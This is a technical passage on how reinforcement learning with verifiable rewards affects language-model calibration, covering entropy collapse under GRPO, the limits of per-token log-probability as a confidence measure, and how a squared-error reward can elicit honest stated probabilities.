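
A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. If the only sign of the model's confidence is how often it gives each answer, calibration conflicts with accuracy, as in the example with two treatments.

A reward for correct answers resolves this conflict in favour of accuracy. Suppose that, on some questions, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. The average rewards are then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If π0 gives them equal probability, the target at β = 0.1 answers A 98% of the time. A β of 0.47 would reproduce the 70–30 split, but questions with a 90–10 split would need a β of 0.36, so no single value keeps the model calibrated on both.

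Certainty is justified on a training problem with a known answer, because the checker has confirmed that answer. But the model may be just as certain on new problems, where its answers have not been checked.

Jin and colleagues report that miscalibration worsens as entropy collapses. They compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had the higher probability. After GRPO, both were more probable and the gap between them was narrower. An entropy bonus (coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002) reduced both effects, and a negative bonus of −0.001 made them worse, so the four runs ranked the same on miscalibration as on entropy collapse. They note that this agrees with a 2025 study by Bereket and Leskovec, who found that GRPO causes overconfidence when outcomes are random.

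Part of this result is nearly true by definition, because a fall in entropy per token means that the model's own responses have become more probable on average. The narrower gap is more informative, since it means that probability has become a worse guide to which responses are correct. But the gap measures only how well probability separates correct responses from incorrect ones, and a model can separate them well while being overconfident about all of them.

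Log-probability per token is also a poor measure of confidence in the final answer. If a model is certain of the first 499 tokens of a solution and gives the last token, the answer, a probability of 0.5, the average is only −0.0014 nats. A model that writes in a fixed style would therefore appear confident on this measure. A more direct test would be to group sampled solutions by final answer and compare each answer's share with its accuracy.

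A model can also express its uncertainty without producing random outputs. Suppose it must output a probability that A is right, and the reward is minus the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if A is right and 0 if not. If A is right 70% of the time, always outputting 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. The reward-maximising model therefore outputs 70% every time, which accurately expresses its uncertainty even though the output has no entropy.

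This works only where someone can eventually check the outcome, and the model has to generalise the habit to questions that nobody can check. Methods that estimate uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question, such as that of Kuhn and colleagues, would also underestimate the model's uncertainty when its answers are consistent, unless they take the stated probability into account.
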